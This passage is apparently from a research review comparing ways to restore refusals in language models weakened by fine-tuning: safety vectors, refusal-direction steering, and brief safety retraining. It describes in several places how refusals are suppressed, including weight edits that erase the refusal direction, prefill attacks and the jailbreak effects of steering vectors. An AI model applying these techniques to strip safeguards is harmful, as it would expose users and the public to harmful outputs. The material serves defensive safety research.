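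shift = *J̄*δ + (*J*(*x*) − *J̄*)δ + remainder

A steering vector can reproduce the average shift, *J̄*δ, but not the spread, (*J*(*x*) − *J̄*)δ, which differs between requests. The remainder is the error in the first-order approximation. Halving a small δ halves both the average shift and the spread, but cuts the remainder to about a quarter. Scaling down the safety vector therefore makes the approximation more accurate, but leaves the spread just as large relative to the average shift.

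Part of the remainder comes from layers acting on each other's changes. Suppose a number passes through two layers that each multiply it by 1. Raising both multipliers to 1.1 gives 1.21, close to the first-order prediction of 1.2. Raising both to 2 gives 4, while the prediction is 3.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) writes the first-order effect of changing one layer's weights by Δ*W* as *D*(*x*)Δ*Wc*(*x*), where *c*(*x*) is the layer's input and *D*(*x*) describes how the rest of the computation transforms a small change in the layer's output. Changing earlier layers also changes *c*(*x*). A rank-one edit such as SPECTRA moves the edited layer's output along the same direction *u* for every request, but the resulting change in later layers is along *D*(*x*)*u*, which can differ between requests.

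### Where the approximation holds

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, tested the first-order link on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using true and false statements based on BoolQ. They took one training step, averaged the resulting shift in activations over examples, and compared it with a steering vector built separately from 80 labelled pairs. The cosine similarity between the two peaked at about 0.58, in the later layers. Two random directions in such a large space would have a similarity near zero, so the match is real but partial, with about a third of each vector's squared length lying along the other. Adding the averaged shift to the original model's activations raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points, about as much as the labelled steering vector did. The similarity collapsed when the training step was ten times larger.

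Full fine-tuning takes many steps and can move the weights outside the range where the first-order approximation works. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP models were much less accurate on their own tasks when they replaced each network with its first-order approximation. The approximation did better when they subtracted task vectors to make a model forget a task. Average accuracy on the forgotten tasks fell to 14.8%, compared with 24.0% for the real network, at almost the same accuracy on a control task. Because the two behave differently, a first-order calculation on a large safety vector may not predict what the repaired model does.

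### Steering that depends on the input

The problem of spread is smaller when the added vector depends on the activations. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of steering at every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. One kind added a constant vector. The other used a rank-one adapter, which adds a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the activations. Averaged over six reasoning and maths tasks, constant vectors came within 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points of full fine-tuning, depending on the model. Rank-one adapters came within 0.9 to 2.8 points and did better than constant vectors on three of the four models.

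Constant vectors did well here partly because Adila and colleagues trained them for each task. They also added a vector at every layer, and later layers can turn a constant shift into one that depends on the input. The results show that constant vectors can teach a model a task, but not that they make the same internal changes as fine-tuning.

Even input-dependent steering can't reproduce every weight change. In each layer, the MLP computes *F*(*x*) and a skip connection adds the input *x*, giving *x* + *F*(*x*). Adila and colleagues prove that changing the MLP's output weights affects only *F*(*x*), while linear steering after the addition affects the whole sum.

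For example, suppose *F* keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs of 1 and −1, the sum of the input and the MLP's output is 2 and −1. A weight change that doubles the MLP's output changes these sums to 3 and −1. Multiplying the original sums by 1.5 gives 3 and −1.5, and adding a constant 1 gives 3 and 0. Both kinds of steering match the weight change only on the positive input.

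### Matching curves in *Why Steering Works*

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe weight changes and steering as two forms of "dynamic weight updates". For a layer with input *x*, weights *W* and bias *b*, they write the change in the output as:

Δ*h* = *m*₁Δ*Wx* + *m*₂Δ*b*

The numbers *m*₁ and *m*₂ are strengths. LoRA uses only the Δ*W* term, steering uses only the Δ*b* term, and ordinary fine-tuning can use both. This one-layer equivalence is exact, but the methods aren't interchangeable, because only the Δ*W* term depends on the input.

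Xu and colleagues then compared the methods' effects as their strength increased. They trained weight changes, LoRA updates and steering vectors at one layer in each of two chat models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The target behaviours were psychopathic personality answers, power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite. "Preference" measured how much more likely the model was to give the first answer than the second. "Utility" measured how likely it was to give either, as a sign that it could still do the task.

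All three methods produced similar curves. Preference rose roughly in proportion to strength at first, then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the push grew. Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that a strong push moves activations outside the region where later layers can process them properly. They model preference as:

preference = (α*m* + β)*D*(*m*) + *b*

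Here *m* is the strength, α measures how well the push lines up with the behaviour, and β and *b* are constants fitted to the data. *D*(*m*) shrinks as the activations leave the usual region. The formula fitted most of the curves almost perfectly, but it has up to nine adjustable parameters, so a good fit to a smooth curve is weak evidence for the explanation. That explanation would account for the collapse in refusals when Seth and colleagues applied a safety vector at full strength.

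The methods could also produce similar curves while affecting different questions. A LoRA update that raises preference strongly on half of the questions could have the same average effect as a steering vector that raises it moderately on all of them.

How researchers obtained the steering vector mattered more than whether they changed weights or activations. On Gemma, ordinary training raised the power-seeking score from 1.87 out of 4 to 3.50 with weight changes, 3.41 with LoRA and 3.30 with a steering vector. A steering vector computed as a difference of means, the method used to find the refusal direction, reached 2.95. On the psychopathy test, the unsteered model scored 50%, the difference of means 53% and the trained vector 97%. A refusal direction could therefore do worse than a safety vector just because the direction is poorly chosen. But Xu and colleagues didn't test refusal, and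 they describe safety-critical content as largely unexplored.

### Converting weights into vectors in *First-Order Steering*

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn a LoRA update into a steering vector by using the average shift from the first-order expansion:

*v* = average over prompts of *J*(*x*)δ

They show that this average is the constant vector with the smallest squared error, as in the one-layer example. They combine several behaviours by computing a vector for each and adding the vectors.

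They also prove bounds on both sources of error. The bound on the remainder grows with the square of the strength and with the network's curvature, which measures how quickly its slopes change. For the spread, they prove:

average squared spread ≤ *L*²*Q*²/2

*L* is the largest distance between any two input activations in the data, and *Q* limits how quickly the shift can change as the activations change. The bound is loose even in the simple example with diag(2, 1), where *L*² is 2 and *Q*² is 5, giving a bound of 5 when the actual squared spread is 1.25. Kunda and colleagues use the bound mainly as a guide for HeRD-Merging, their method for combining LoRA updates. The method adds small corrections trained partly to reduce curvature and spread.

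Kunda and colleagues tested three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points, and pompous, archaic language) but not refusal. A trained classifier checked whether each answer showed the requested style, alone or in combination with the others. With steering at one layer, their vectors averaged 46.4% adherence, compared with 27.4% for difference-of-means vectors. The merged weights reached 79.9%, but they changed every layer. They also tested steering at every layer, which is a fairer comparison. The table shows results with HeRD-Merging.

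| Adherence (%) | Steering, one layer | Steering, all layers | Merged weights | Analogies only: steering, all layers | Analogies only: merged weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 66.0 | 86.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 | 0.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 | 0.3 | 61.5 |

On Qwen, steering at all layers came fairly close to the merged weights. On Mistral and Gemma, it achieved at most half the adherence of the merged weights, and the analogies disappeared almost completely. Steering did better on bullet points, with 64.7% adherence against 93.8% for the merged weights on Mistral and 56.9% against 93.2% on Gemma, although these models presumably use bullet points in some answers anyway.

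Spread could explain this pattern. Bullet points look much the same whatever the question, while a good analogy depends on the subject, so the weights may need to shift the activations differently for each prompt. But Kunda and colleagues applied the vectors at full strength, where the remainder could also be large, and they didn't measure the two errors separately. Repeating the comparison with weaker updates would help tell them apart, because the remainder should shrink faster than the spread.

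For refusal, researchers could use the same conversion to turn a safety vector into a steering vector, then compare the two on harmful and harmless requests. If the safety vector's advantage comes from spread, the steering vector should cause more false refusals at the same rate of harmful compliance.

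## Do the two repairs recover the same requests?

No published study seems to have checked whether a safety vector and a refusal direction recover the same requests. The closest is Chhabra and colleagues' comparison of six methods, which counts false refusals but not recovered requests.

Two repairs that work the same way could also recover different requests. For example, both might push activations along the refusal direction, but the safety vector might push hardest on requests about weapons while the refusal-direction repair pushes equally on all requests. Repairs that work differently could still recover the same requests. One might strengthen the refusal signal halfway through the network while the other makes refusal words more likely in the last layer, yet both could recover the requests that the model was already close to refusing.

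A customer deciding whether to use both repairs needs to know which requests each one recovers. For security, it matters more whether both repairs depend on the same direction, because a jailbreak that suppresses that direction could then defeat both.

### What average rates leave open

Take an invented case in which a compromised model has lost 200 refusals. The safety vector recovers 160 of them and the refusal direction recovers 150. Those totals are compatible with very different overlaps:

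| | Both recover | Only the safety vector | Only the refusal direction | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest possible overlap | 110 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 120 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Largest possible overlap | 150 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The two sets must fit into 200 requests, so they overlap on at least 160 + 150 − 200 = 110. At that minimum, every lost refusal is recovered by at least one repair. At the maximum overlap of 150, the refusal direction recovers nothing that the safety vector misses. Two unrelated repairs would overlap on an average of 160 × 150 / 200 = 120 requests by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so their overlap would usually be between 115 and 125.

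An overlap well above 125 still wouldn't prove that the repairs work the same way, because some requests are easier to recover than others. Suppose 100 of the lost requests are easy and both repairs recover all of them. Of the 100 hard ones, the safety vector recovers 60 and the refusal direction independently recovers 50. They would then share about 30 hard requests, for a total overlap of 130. That is four standard deviations above chance, but only because both repairs recover the easy requests.

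An overlap below 150 doesn't prove that the two repairs work differently either. Even two safety vectors made from different harmful examples wouldn't recover exactly the same requests. Fine-tuning is also noisy. Cao and colleagues trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds, and harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26.

### Using both kinds of repair at once

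*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) combines a weight repair with an activation repair and tests each separately. The weight repair is RESTA with a trimmed safety vector, in which the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values are kept and the rest are set to zero.

For the activation repair, they took about 30 harmful questions and ran the model on each one twice, once followed by a harmful answer and once by a safe answer. They recorded the difference in activations at the last token and found the main direction of these differences. They then added a multiple of that direction at every layer and token, and rescaled the activations to their original length. The direction contrasts safe with harmful answers, so it isn't quite a refusal direction, which contrasts harmful with harmless requests.

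The table shows results for three fine-tuned models, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over four of the paper's five sets of harmful questions. The table omits the fifth set, NicheHazardQA, because Hazra and colleagues built both repairs from it.

| Harmful compliance (%) | No repair | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WizardMath | 74.1 | 51.2 | 75.5 | 33.8 |
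| Llama-2, maths | 47.5 | 22.4 | 35.4 | 15.1 |
| Llama-2, code | 80.3 | 54.6 | 76.9 | 49.7 |

The combination beat either repair alone on every model and test set, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of questions, it lowered the code model's harmful compliance to 47.0%, compared with 47.5% for the weight repair alone. Each repair therefore adds something to the other, at least on average.

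WizardMath is the odd case because the activation repair did nothing useful by itself but cut harmful compliance by another 17 points once the weight repair was in place. If each repair recovered its own set of requests, a repair with no net effect alone should have added little. One possible explanation is that both repairs push the model toward the same threshold for refusing. For example, if the model refuses a request only when the total push reaches 1, a weight repair that supplies 0.7 and an activation repair that supplies 0.4 would each fail alone but succeed together. That would fit a shared route, although two separate routes that both raise the probability of refusal could also add up this way.

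The second repair may also have helped for simpler reasons. In the combined method, Hazra and colleagues computed the activation vector on the model they had already repaired, so it wasn't the same vector they tested alone. A model that refuses more often may give a better vector. They also didn't search for the best strengths, so the second repair may have helped only because the first was too weak. Doubling the strength of the weight repair would have been a useful control.

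The gains probably don't come from refusing more harmless requests. On XSTest, the combination lowered false refusals in all three fine-tuned models, for example from 10.4% to 7.4% in the maths version of Llama-2. But the paper doesn't report these rates for each part separately. It also doesn't report which requests each part recovered, so its results can't fill in the invented table above.

### Refusals that returned while the edit stayed

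Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found that refusals can come back without the original weights coming back. They began with five aligned chat models of 3 to 14 billion weights and wrote a refusal-suppressing edit into the matrices that add to the residual stream:

*W*′ = *W* − *add*ᵀ*W*

Here *d* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Glass and colleagues used *a* = 1 for the three Llama models, so the edited matrix's output has no component along *d*. For Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, they used strengths that varied by layer.

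The edit cut the average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Glass and colleagues then fully fine-tuned each model on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, and the average rose to 61%. Rates for individual models ranged from 45% for Llama-3-8B to 86% for Qwen3-14B. SOLAR's rate rose from 4% to 62%, slightly above its original 60%.

To see whether training had reversed the edit, they compared how strongly the matrices write along *d* at each stage:

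share undone = (‖*d*ᵀ*W*(fine-tuned)‖ − ‖*d*ᵀ*W*(edited)‖) / (‖*d*ᵀ*W*(original)‖ − ‖*d*ᵀ*W*(edited)‖)

In these five runs, the share averaged 1.0% and never exceeded 1.9%. (The paper's headline figure of 0.4% averages all 20 runs, including those with a different edit to shorten answers and those with reinforcement learning.) Glass and colleagues conclude that the models came to refuse in other ways.

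The models clearly didn't need their old weights restored. It is less certain whether they also stopped using the old direction, because a tiny change in the weights could restore most of the signal that matters. Suppose *d*ᵀ*W* originally has length 10, spread over many input patterns, and only 0.2 of it responds to the pattern that distinguishes harmful requests. If fine-tuning restores only that 0.2, harmful requests stand out along *d* as much as they did originally, but the formula gives only 2%. The measurements allow for this possibility, since fine-tuning changed what the matrices write along *d* about 2.5 times as much as what they write along a random direction.

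A direct check would be to erase *d* from the fine-tuned models' activations and see whether they stop refusing. Glass and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't do this. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado came closest, with a one-layer test on Llama-3. After the model was trained on written refusals, erasing a recomputed direction barely reduced its refusals, which is better evidence for a new route.

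Both experiments involve training on refusals, which adding a safety vector doesn't. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, or roughly 260 of the examples they used. When they used reinforcement learning on a dataset with harmful prompts but no written refusals, the refusal rate stayed at 7%. The settings differed too much to attribute the different outcomes to the written refusals alone, but those are the most likely cause. Glass and colleagues had also removed refusal deliberately, which may leave a model in a different state from one that lost some refusals during a harmless fine-tune. Their result shows that a second route is possible, but it can't show that adding a safety vector works that way.

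### One refusal direction or several

A safety vector can restore refusals through a different mechanism only if the model has one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for alternatives in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models. They trained a direction by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, while erasing it should make the model answer harmful ones and barely change its answers to harmless ones.

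They then trained sets of directions *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ at right angles to one another, so that every positive mixture also controls refusal:

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with every λ at least 0

Such a set of mixtures forms a cone, and Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions. A five-dimensional cone doesn't necessarily mean five separate mechanisms, because later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another, even if the two start at right angles. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the activations along the other unaffected across the layers, and they found several refusal directions that met it.

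The choice of refusal direction also affects how well a repair appears to work. On XSTest, models refused more harmful requests with the trained directions than with the difference of means, at the same rate of false refusals. The result of comparing a safety vector with a refusal direction could therefore depend on how researchers compute the direction.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. The kinds ranged from refusals of harmful requests, such as hate speech or help with crimes, to refusals of incomplete questions and requests for something the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

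Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, and Joad and colleagues describe refusal as a single control knob. That conclusion rests partly on experiments that added the directions very strongly. At the strengths in their main results, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, whichever direction they added. When a model refuses nearly everything, any two directions will make it refuse nearly the same requests.

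Their erasure results are more informative. On Gemma, erasing a single type's direction stopped 0% to 14% of the refusals in a test pool covering all 11 types, while erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all the types stopped 81%. Erasing the mixed direction stopped 70% of refusals on Llama-3-8B and 87% on Qwen-7B, again more than erasing any single type's direction.

A simple model explains how a mixture can do so much better than its components. Suppose each type's direction is an equal blend of a shared core and a part unique to that type, all at right angles to one another. Two types then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Erasing one type's direction removes half of the core, which may leave enough for the model to refuse. Erasing the average of all 11 directions removes 92% of the core, because the unique parts mostly average out.

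Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a small number of more interpretable features. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, and others were specific to one topic or way of phrasing a refusal. This is compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, since several directions could all share the core. It is harder to reconcile with several fully independent directions, unless the core has more than one dimension.

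*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions, so erasing a single direction weakens refusal less. The two repairs might therefore work through the same mechanism in one model but not in another.

### The case for a shared route

The argument that both repairs work through the refusal direction needs three premises:

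1. Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals by moving harmful requests back along the refusal direction.
2. A safety vector moves those requests forward along it again.
3. That movement is what makes the model refuse.

There is good evidence for the movement in premise 1, which is largest for the requests a model goes on to answer, but there is not yet good evidence that this movement causes the model to answer them.

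Nobody seems to have measured premise 2, although doing so would require little more than running a repaired model and recording its activations. The closest evidence is again from *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, which reports that training on the first words of answers to harmful prompts shifts activations partly along the refusal directions, with the sign of the shift depending on the answer. Safety vectors come from roughly this kind of training, because researchers make the unaligned copy by teaching it to comply. They therefore probably overlap with the refusal direction, but the overlap could be small.

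Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of premise 3 in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They studied steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, which aren't meant to affect refusal, and found that many of them changed how often jailbreaks worked. For one type of jailbreak, the cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect in five of six models.

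But when Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the effect on jailbreaks typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or that later layers may recreate the removed part. In the second case, 15% to 25% underestimates how much the refusal direction matters. Either way, a high cosine similarity between a safety vector's average shift and the refusal direction wouldn't establish premise 3.

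Even if all three premises hold, the two repairs might not recover the same requests, because a safety vector can shift each request by a different amount, while plain activation addition shifts them all equally.

### The case for separate routes

The opposing argument requires both that a model can refuse without its original refusal direction and that a safety vector uses that ability. Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions support the first premise, as does the failed erasure in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's model. Glass and colleagues' result supports it less strongly, for the reason given above.

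The second premise has only indirect support. Ma and colleagues' failure to repair the Alpaca merge suggests that a safety vector doesn't simply reverse the damage in the weights. But different weight changes can have the same effect on activations, so the vector could still restore the old signal by changing other weights.

The two repairs also change different parts of the network. SPECTRA compensates at a single later layer for a signal lost earlier, while a safety vector also changes the earlier layers and might restore the signal where it was lost. In that case, the activations under the two repairs would differ in the earlier layers and become similar in later ones.

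The two repairs seem more likely to recover some of the same requests than all or none of them. Joad and colleagues' mixed direction carries most refusals in intact models, so the repairs could be fully separate only if one of them restored refusals without using that direction. But there is so little evidence on safety vectors themselves that a single good experiment could overturn this guess.

### A test that could settle both questions

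The experiment would start with several aligned models, each fine-tuned on harmless data with several random seeds. The test set would consist of requests that the aligned model refuses and the compromised model answers, and it would need many of them. Cao and colleagues evaluated 288 harmful requests, and each LoRA fine-tune that weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals would have yielded about 100 to 170 such requests. Divided among ten types of harm, they would average at most 17 per type. A study with several languages would need thousands of requests.

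Researchers would adjust the strength of each repair on a separate set of prompts until both cause the same rate of false refusals, say 5%, then repeat the comparison at a few other rates. Otherwise the stronger repair would recover more requests just by refusing more of everything. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) similarly compares methods at matched refusal rates, but it matches them on harmful requests. Matching on false refusals suits this question better because the number of recovered requests can still vary.

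OR-Bench-Hard would be a good source of harmless prompts. Even in the aligned models, Cao and colleagues' probes at the end of the chat template flagged 47% to 83% of these prompts as harmful. A repair that indiscriminately strengthens the signal at that token should therefore make the model refuse more of them.

The test should also include harmful requests that the compromised model still refuses, in case a repair breaks some of those refusals. Joad and colleagues' test set is a useful template, with 50 prompts in each of four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered.

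For each pair of repairs, the researchers would count the requests recovered by both, by only one and by neither, separately for each type of harm and each language. Using translations of the same requests would keep the content constant. The repairs could well differ by language. *Minionese* (2026) notes that the finding that a single direction controls refusal first came from English, but *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that the direction carries over to other languages. RESTA's safety vector, which was made from English data, worked less well in Chinese. A refusal direction might therefore recover Chinese requests that a safety vector misses.

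**Compare the overlap with a floor and a ceiling.** The floor is the overlap expected by chance. It should be calculated within groups of requests that have the same harm type, language and difficulty, and then added up. The compromised model's own probability of refusing a request would be a reasonable measure of difficulty. The ceiling comes from repeating each repair with new data, for example two safety vectors made from different harmful examples and two refusal directions computed from different prompts. If the repairs all recover similar numbers of requests, the result can be put on a simple scale:

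similarity = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (overlap between repeats − chance overlap)

Suppose the two repairs would share 120 recovered requests by chance, and repeats of the same repair share 140. An observed overlap of 138 would score 0.9, because it is 90% of the way from 120 to 140, and the two repairs would be nearly as alike as two versions of the same one. An overlap of 124 would score 0.2. The comparison should also include a random weight change of the same size as the safety vector, because some borderline requests may be refused again after any disturbance to the weights.

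**Block the refusal direction.** To measure the route, researchers would run the model repaired with a safety vector, but hold its activations along the refusal direction at the values they have in the compromised model:

*h*′ = *h*(repaired) − *r̂r̂*ᵀ(*h*(repaired) − *h*(compromised))

Here *r̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. This block cancels only the change that the safety vector makes along *r̂*. Erasing the direction entirely would be a poor test because it stops even an intact model from refusing. The block has to apply at every later layer, or the network could recreate the signal, as may have happened in Li and colleagues' experiment. To continue the block after the answer begins, the compromised model can process the same words the repaired model has written.

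The share of the effect that passes through the direction is then:

share = (recovered without the block − recovered with the block) / recovered without the block

If the safety vector recovers 160 requests and only 40 of them remain recovered when *r̂* is blocked, the share lost is 75%. Blocking a random direction would show how much of that loss comes from general disruption to the model. Researchers could also copy only the repaired model's value along *r̂* into the compromised model. If that recovers most of the 160 requests, the change along *r̂* is enough by itself to produce most of the recovery.

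The same measurements should be repeated with Joad and colleagues' mixed direction and with a cone of directions. Suppose blocking a single direction stops 30% of the recovered refusals and blocking a five-dimensional cone stops 90%. The safety vector would then be working through the refusal mechanism, but mostly through parts that a single refusal direction misses. The first-order conversion from Kunda and colleagues would add a low-compute check on the safety vector's average shift. It can't replace blocking directions, because averaging hides differences between requests.

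A low overlap suggests that combining the repairs would help, but the two changes could interfere with each other. To test this, the researchers would apply both at reduced strength, adjust them to the same rate of false refusals as before, and count the recovered requests again. In the invented example, the combination would help a customer only if it recovered more than the 160 requests that the safety vector recovers alone.

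## How do other repairs compare, such as brief safety retraining?

Safety vectors and refusal directions are attractive partly because they avoid retraining the compromised model. How much this matters depends on how long retraining takes and how much it harms the model. In one study, training on a single example of a refusal restored safety in about a minute. But a retest found that this can erase much of what the model learned from the customer's fine-tuning, and another study that used far more safety data restored only some of the refusals.

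### Training on one refusal

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired compromised models by training them on one harmful request paired with a refusal. The request asked how to bypass system security checks, and the refusal apologised and told the user to follow security guidelines. With one example, the ten epochs of training amounted to ten small updates and took about 0.02 GPU hours on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

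The experiments covered four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which required ten examples. The table shows harmful compliance on HEx-PHI for three of the open models before and after the repair.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (aligned model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
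| Database queries | 18.5 → 0.0 | 34.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 9.7 |
| Maths | 7.6 → 0.0 | 29.4 → 16.4 | 14.5 → 9.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 17.0 | 100.0 → 10.6 |

After the three harmless fine-tunes, the repair never lowered the task score by more than 0.3 points. Every repaired model in the table also complied less often than the aligned model had before fine-tuning.

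The method uses only one example, but finding a good one can require more data. Zhang and colleagues searched 256 candidates for the example that would make the model behave like the aligned model on harmful requests and like the fine-tuned model on the customer's task. This search requires the aligned model, harmful requests and task data. A customer could probably skip it and reuse the published example, since examples chosen from other public datasets worked about as well. But not every refusal works as well. In a Llama-2 model that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, three general refusals reduced the rate to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

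### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with gradients, which give the direction in which a training step moves the weights. They split the gradient from a safety example into rank-one pieces and found that the 20 largest accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. They then compared the main directions from one general refusal with those from the average gradient over the whole candidate set. The overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. If most refusals push the weights in nearly the same directions, training on one can have much the same effect as training on many.

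The low rank is weak evidence, because any short example has a low-rank gradient. For one weight matrix:

gradient = δ₁*x*₁ᵀ + δ₂*x*₂ᵀ + … + δₙ*x*ₙᵀ

Here *x*ᵢ is the matrix's input at token *i*, and δᵢ describes how the training loss depends on the matrix's output at that token. Each token adds a rank-one term to the gradient, so a 40-token example has a gradient of rank at most 40, whether or not it concerns safety.

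The overlap is more informative, but Llama-2 wrote all the refusals in the candidate set, and many of them begin in nearly the same way. The shared directions might therefore mostly make the opening words of a refusal more likely, even in answers to harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they added the leading gradient pieces directly to the weights. At strengths above 1.2, the model began refusing harmless requests and its task score fell quickly.

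### A retest on twelve datasets

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested the one-shot repair as a baseline for its own method, applying it to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B after LoRA fine-tuning on each of twelve harmless datasets. The repair restored safety, reducing average harmful compliance on BeaverTails from 22.4% to 0.7% for Llama and from 19.2% to 4.9% for Qwen.

Average task accuracy fell much more than in the original study, from 69.3% to 54.0% on Llama and from 73.0% to 66.6% on Qwen. The aligned models had scored 47.7% and 53.4% before fine-tuning, so the repair removed about 71% of the gain from fine-tuning on Llama and 33% on Qwen. The Llama figure is within the range that Djuhera and colleagues found for RESTA.

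The losses varied widely by task. Llama's accuracy barely changed on yes-or-no questions, physical reasoning and news sorting. On Alpaca it fell from 39.0% to 15.2%, and on Dolly from 37.8% to 16.9%, both well below the aligned model's scores. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. That is worse than guessing among four options, so the model was probably refusing to answer or ignoring the answer format.

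Zhang and colleagues measured task performance on database queries, maths and summaries, which all have a fairly fixed form of answer. Perhaps a model trained on such a task keeps doing it, while a model trained on open-ended instructions more easily learns to refuse everything. Cao and colleagues found that general instruction data weakened Llama's refusals far more than maths or medical questions did, so the customers who most need the repair might also lose the most from it.

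### Partial recovery with preference data

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used much more safety data and got worse results. They first deliberately removed refusals by training models on 390 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then tried to repair Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with either 950 or 500 examples from two public preference datasets, which pair each request with a better and a worse answer. They used six fine-tuning methods for both steps.

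With the smaller dataset, one round of repair reduced Llama's harmful compliance only from 74% to 63%. The larger dataset worked better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, was usually the most effective method, but it also reduced Llama's general ability the most. LoRA also reduced ability sharply with the smaller dataset, in one case lowering the average score on four ability tests from 77.5 to 55.8. The researchers attribute this drop to weaker instruction-following, so some of the lost points may come from answers in the wrong format.

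Retraining could even make a model less safe. Most of the harmful training had little effect on Gemma, but some of the repairs made it comply with more harmful requests than it did before the repair.

### What could explain the disagreement

The amount of harmful training doesn't explain why only one of the two studies fully restored safety. The one-shot repair worked after 1,000 harmful examples, more than twice as many as the 390 in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*.

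A more likely cause is the answers the models learned from. The one-shot example contains an explicit refusal, whereas the better answer in a preference dataset only has to be less harmful than the worse one and may not be a refusal. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* reports its best recovery from using its own 390 questions instead, with refusals as the better answers. This supports the explanation, although the repair then used the same questions as the attack, which probably helped.

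The tests also differ. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* used 1,900 questions, including requests for legal, financial or health advice. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 35% of all the questions, compared with 1.5% of the HEx-PHI requests in *Safety at One Shot*. A repair that restores refusals of plainly criminal requests could look complete on HEx-PHI but partial on the broader set.

The difference in lost task performance may come from the amount of safety training. Ten updates on one example change a model much less than five epochs on hundreds of examples. In *Safety at One Shot*, adding more safety examples noticeably lowered the task score and improved safety only slightly further. Running the one-shot repair on the deliberately damaged models, with the same 1,900 questions, would show which of these differences matter. To measure false refusals, the test should also include harmless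 requests that look harmful, which neither study used for this purpose.

### Completing the original safety training

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, got nearly complete recovery of safety after harmless fine-tuning, but with a longer repair. They argue that safety training changes the first words of an answer much more than later ones because the training signal weakens as the answer goes on. To find where the training is incomplete, they look for "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does.

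Tokens that are more likely under the base model than after safety training don't by themselves show that the training is incomplete. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so even perfect safety training must make some tokens less likely if it makes others more likely. Bach and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention. When they penalised these tokens while Llama-3.1-8B was generating text, the success rate of prefill attacks, which force an answer to begin with compliant words, fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

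The repair first spends three epochs bringing the compromised model's predictions on maths problems back toward the aligned model's. It then trains for 15 epochs on 330 harmful examples mixed with maths. This stage penalises base-favored tokens and trains the model to match a "teacher" made from two sets of next-token scores:

teacher = 1.2 × aligned − 0.2 × base = aligned + 0.2 × (aligned − base)

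This is the same arithmetic as adding a safety vector, applied to the models' predictions instead of their weights.

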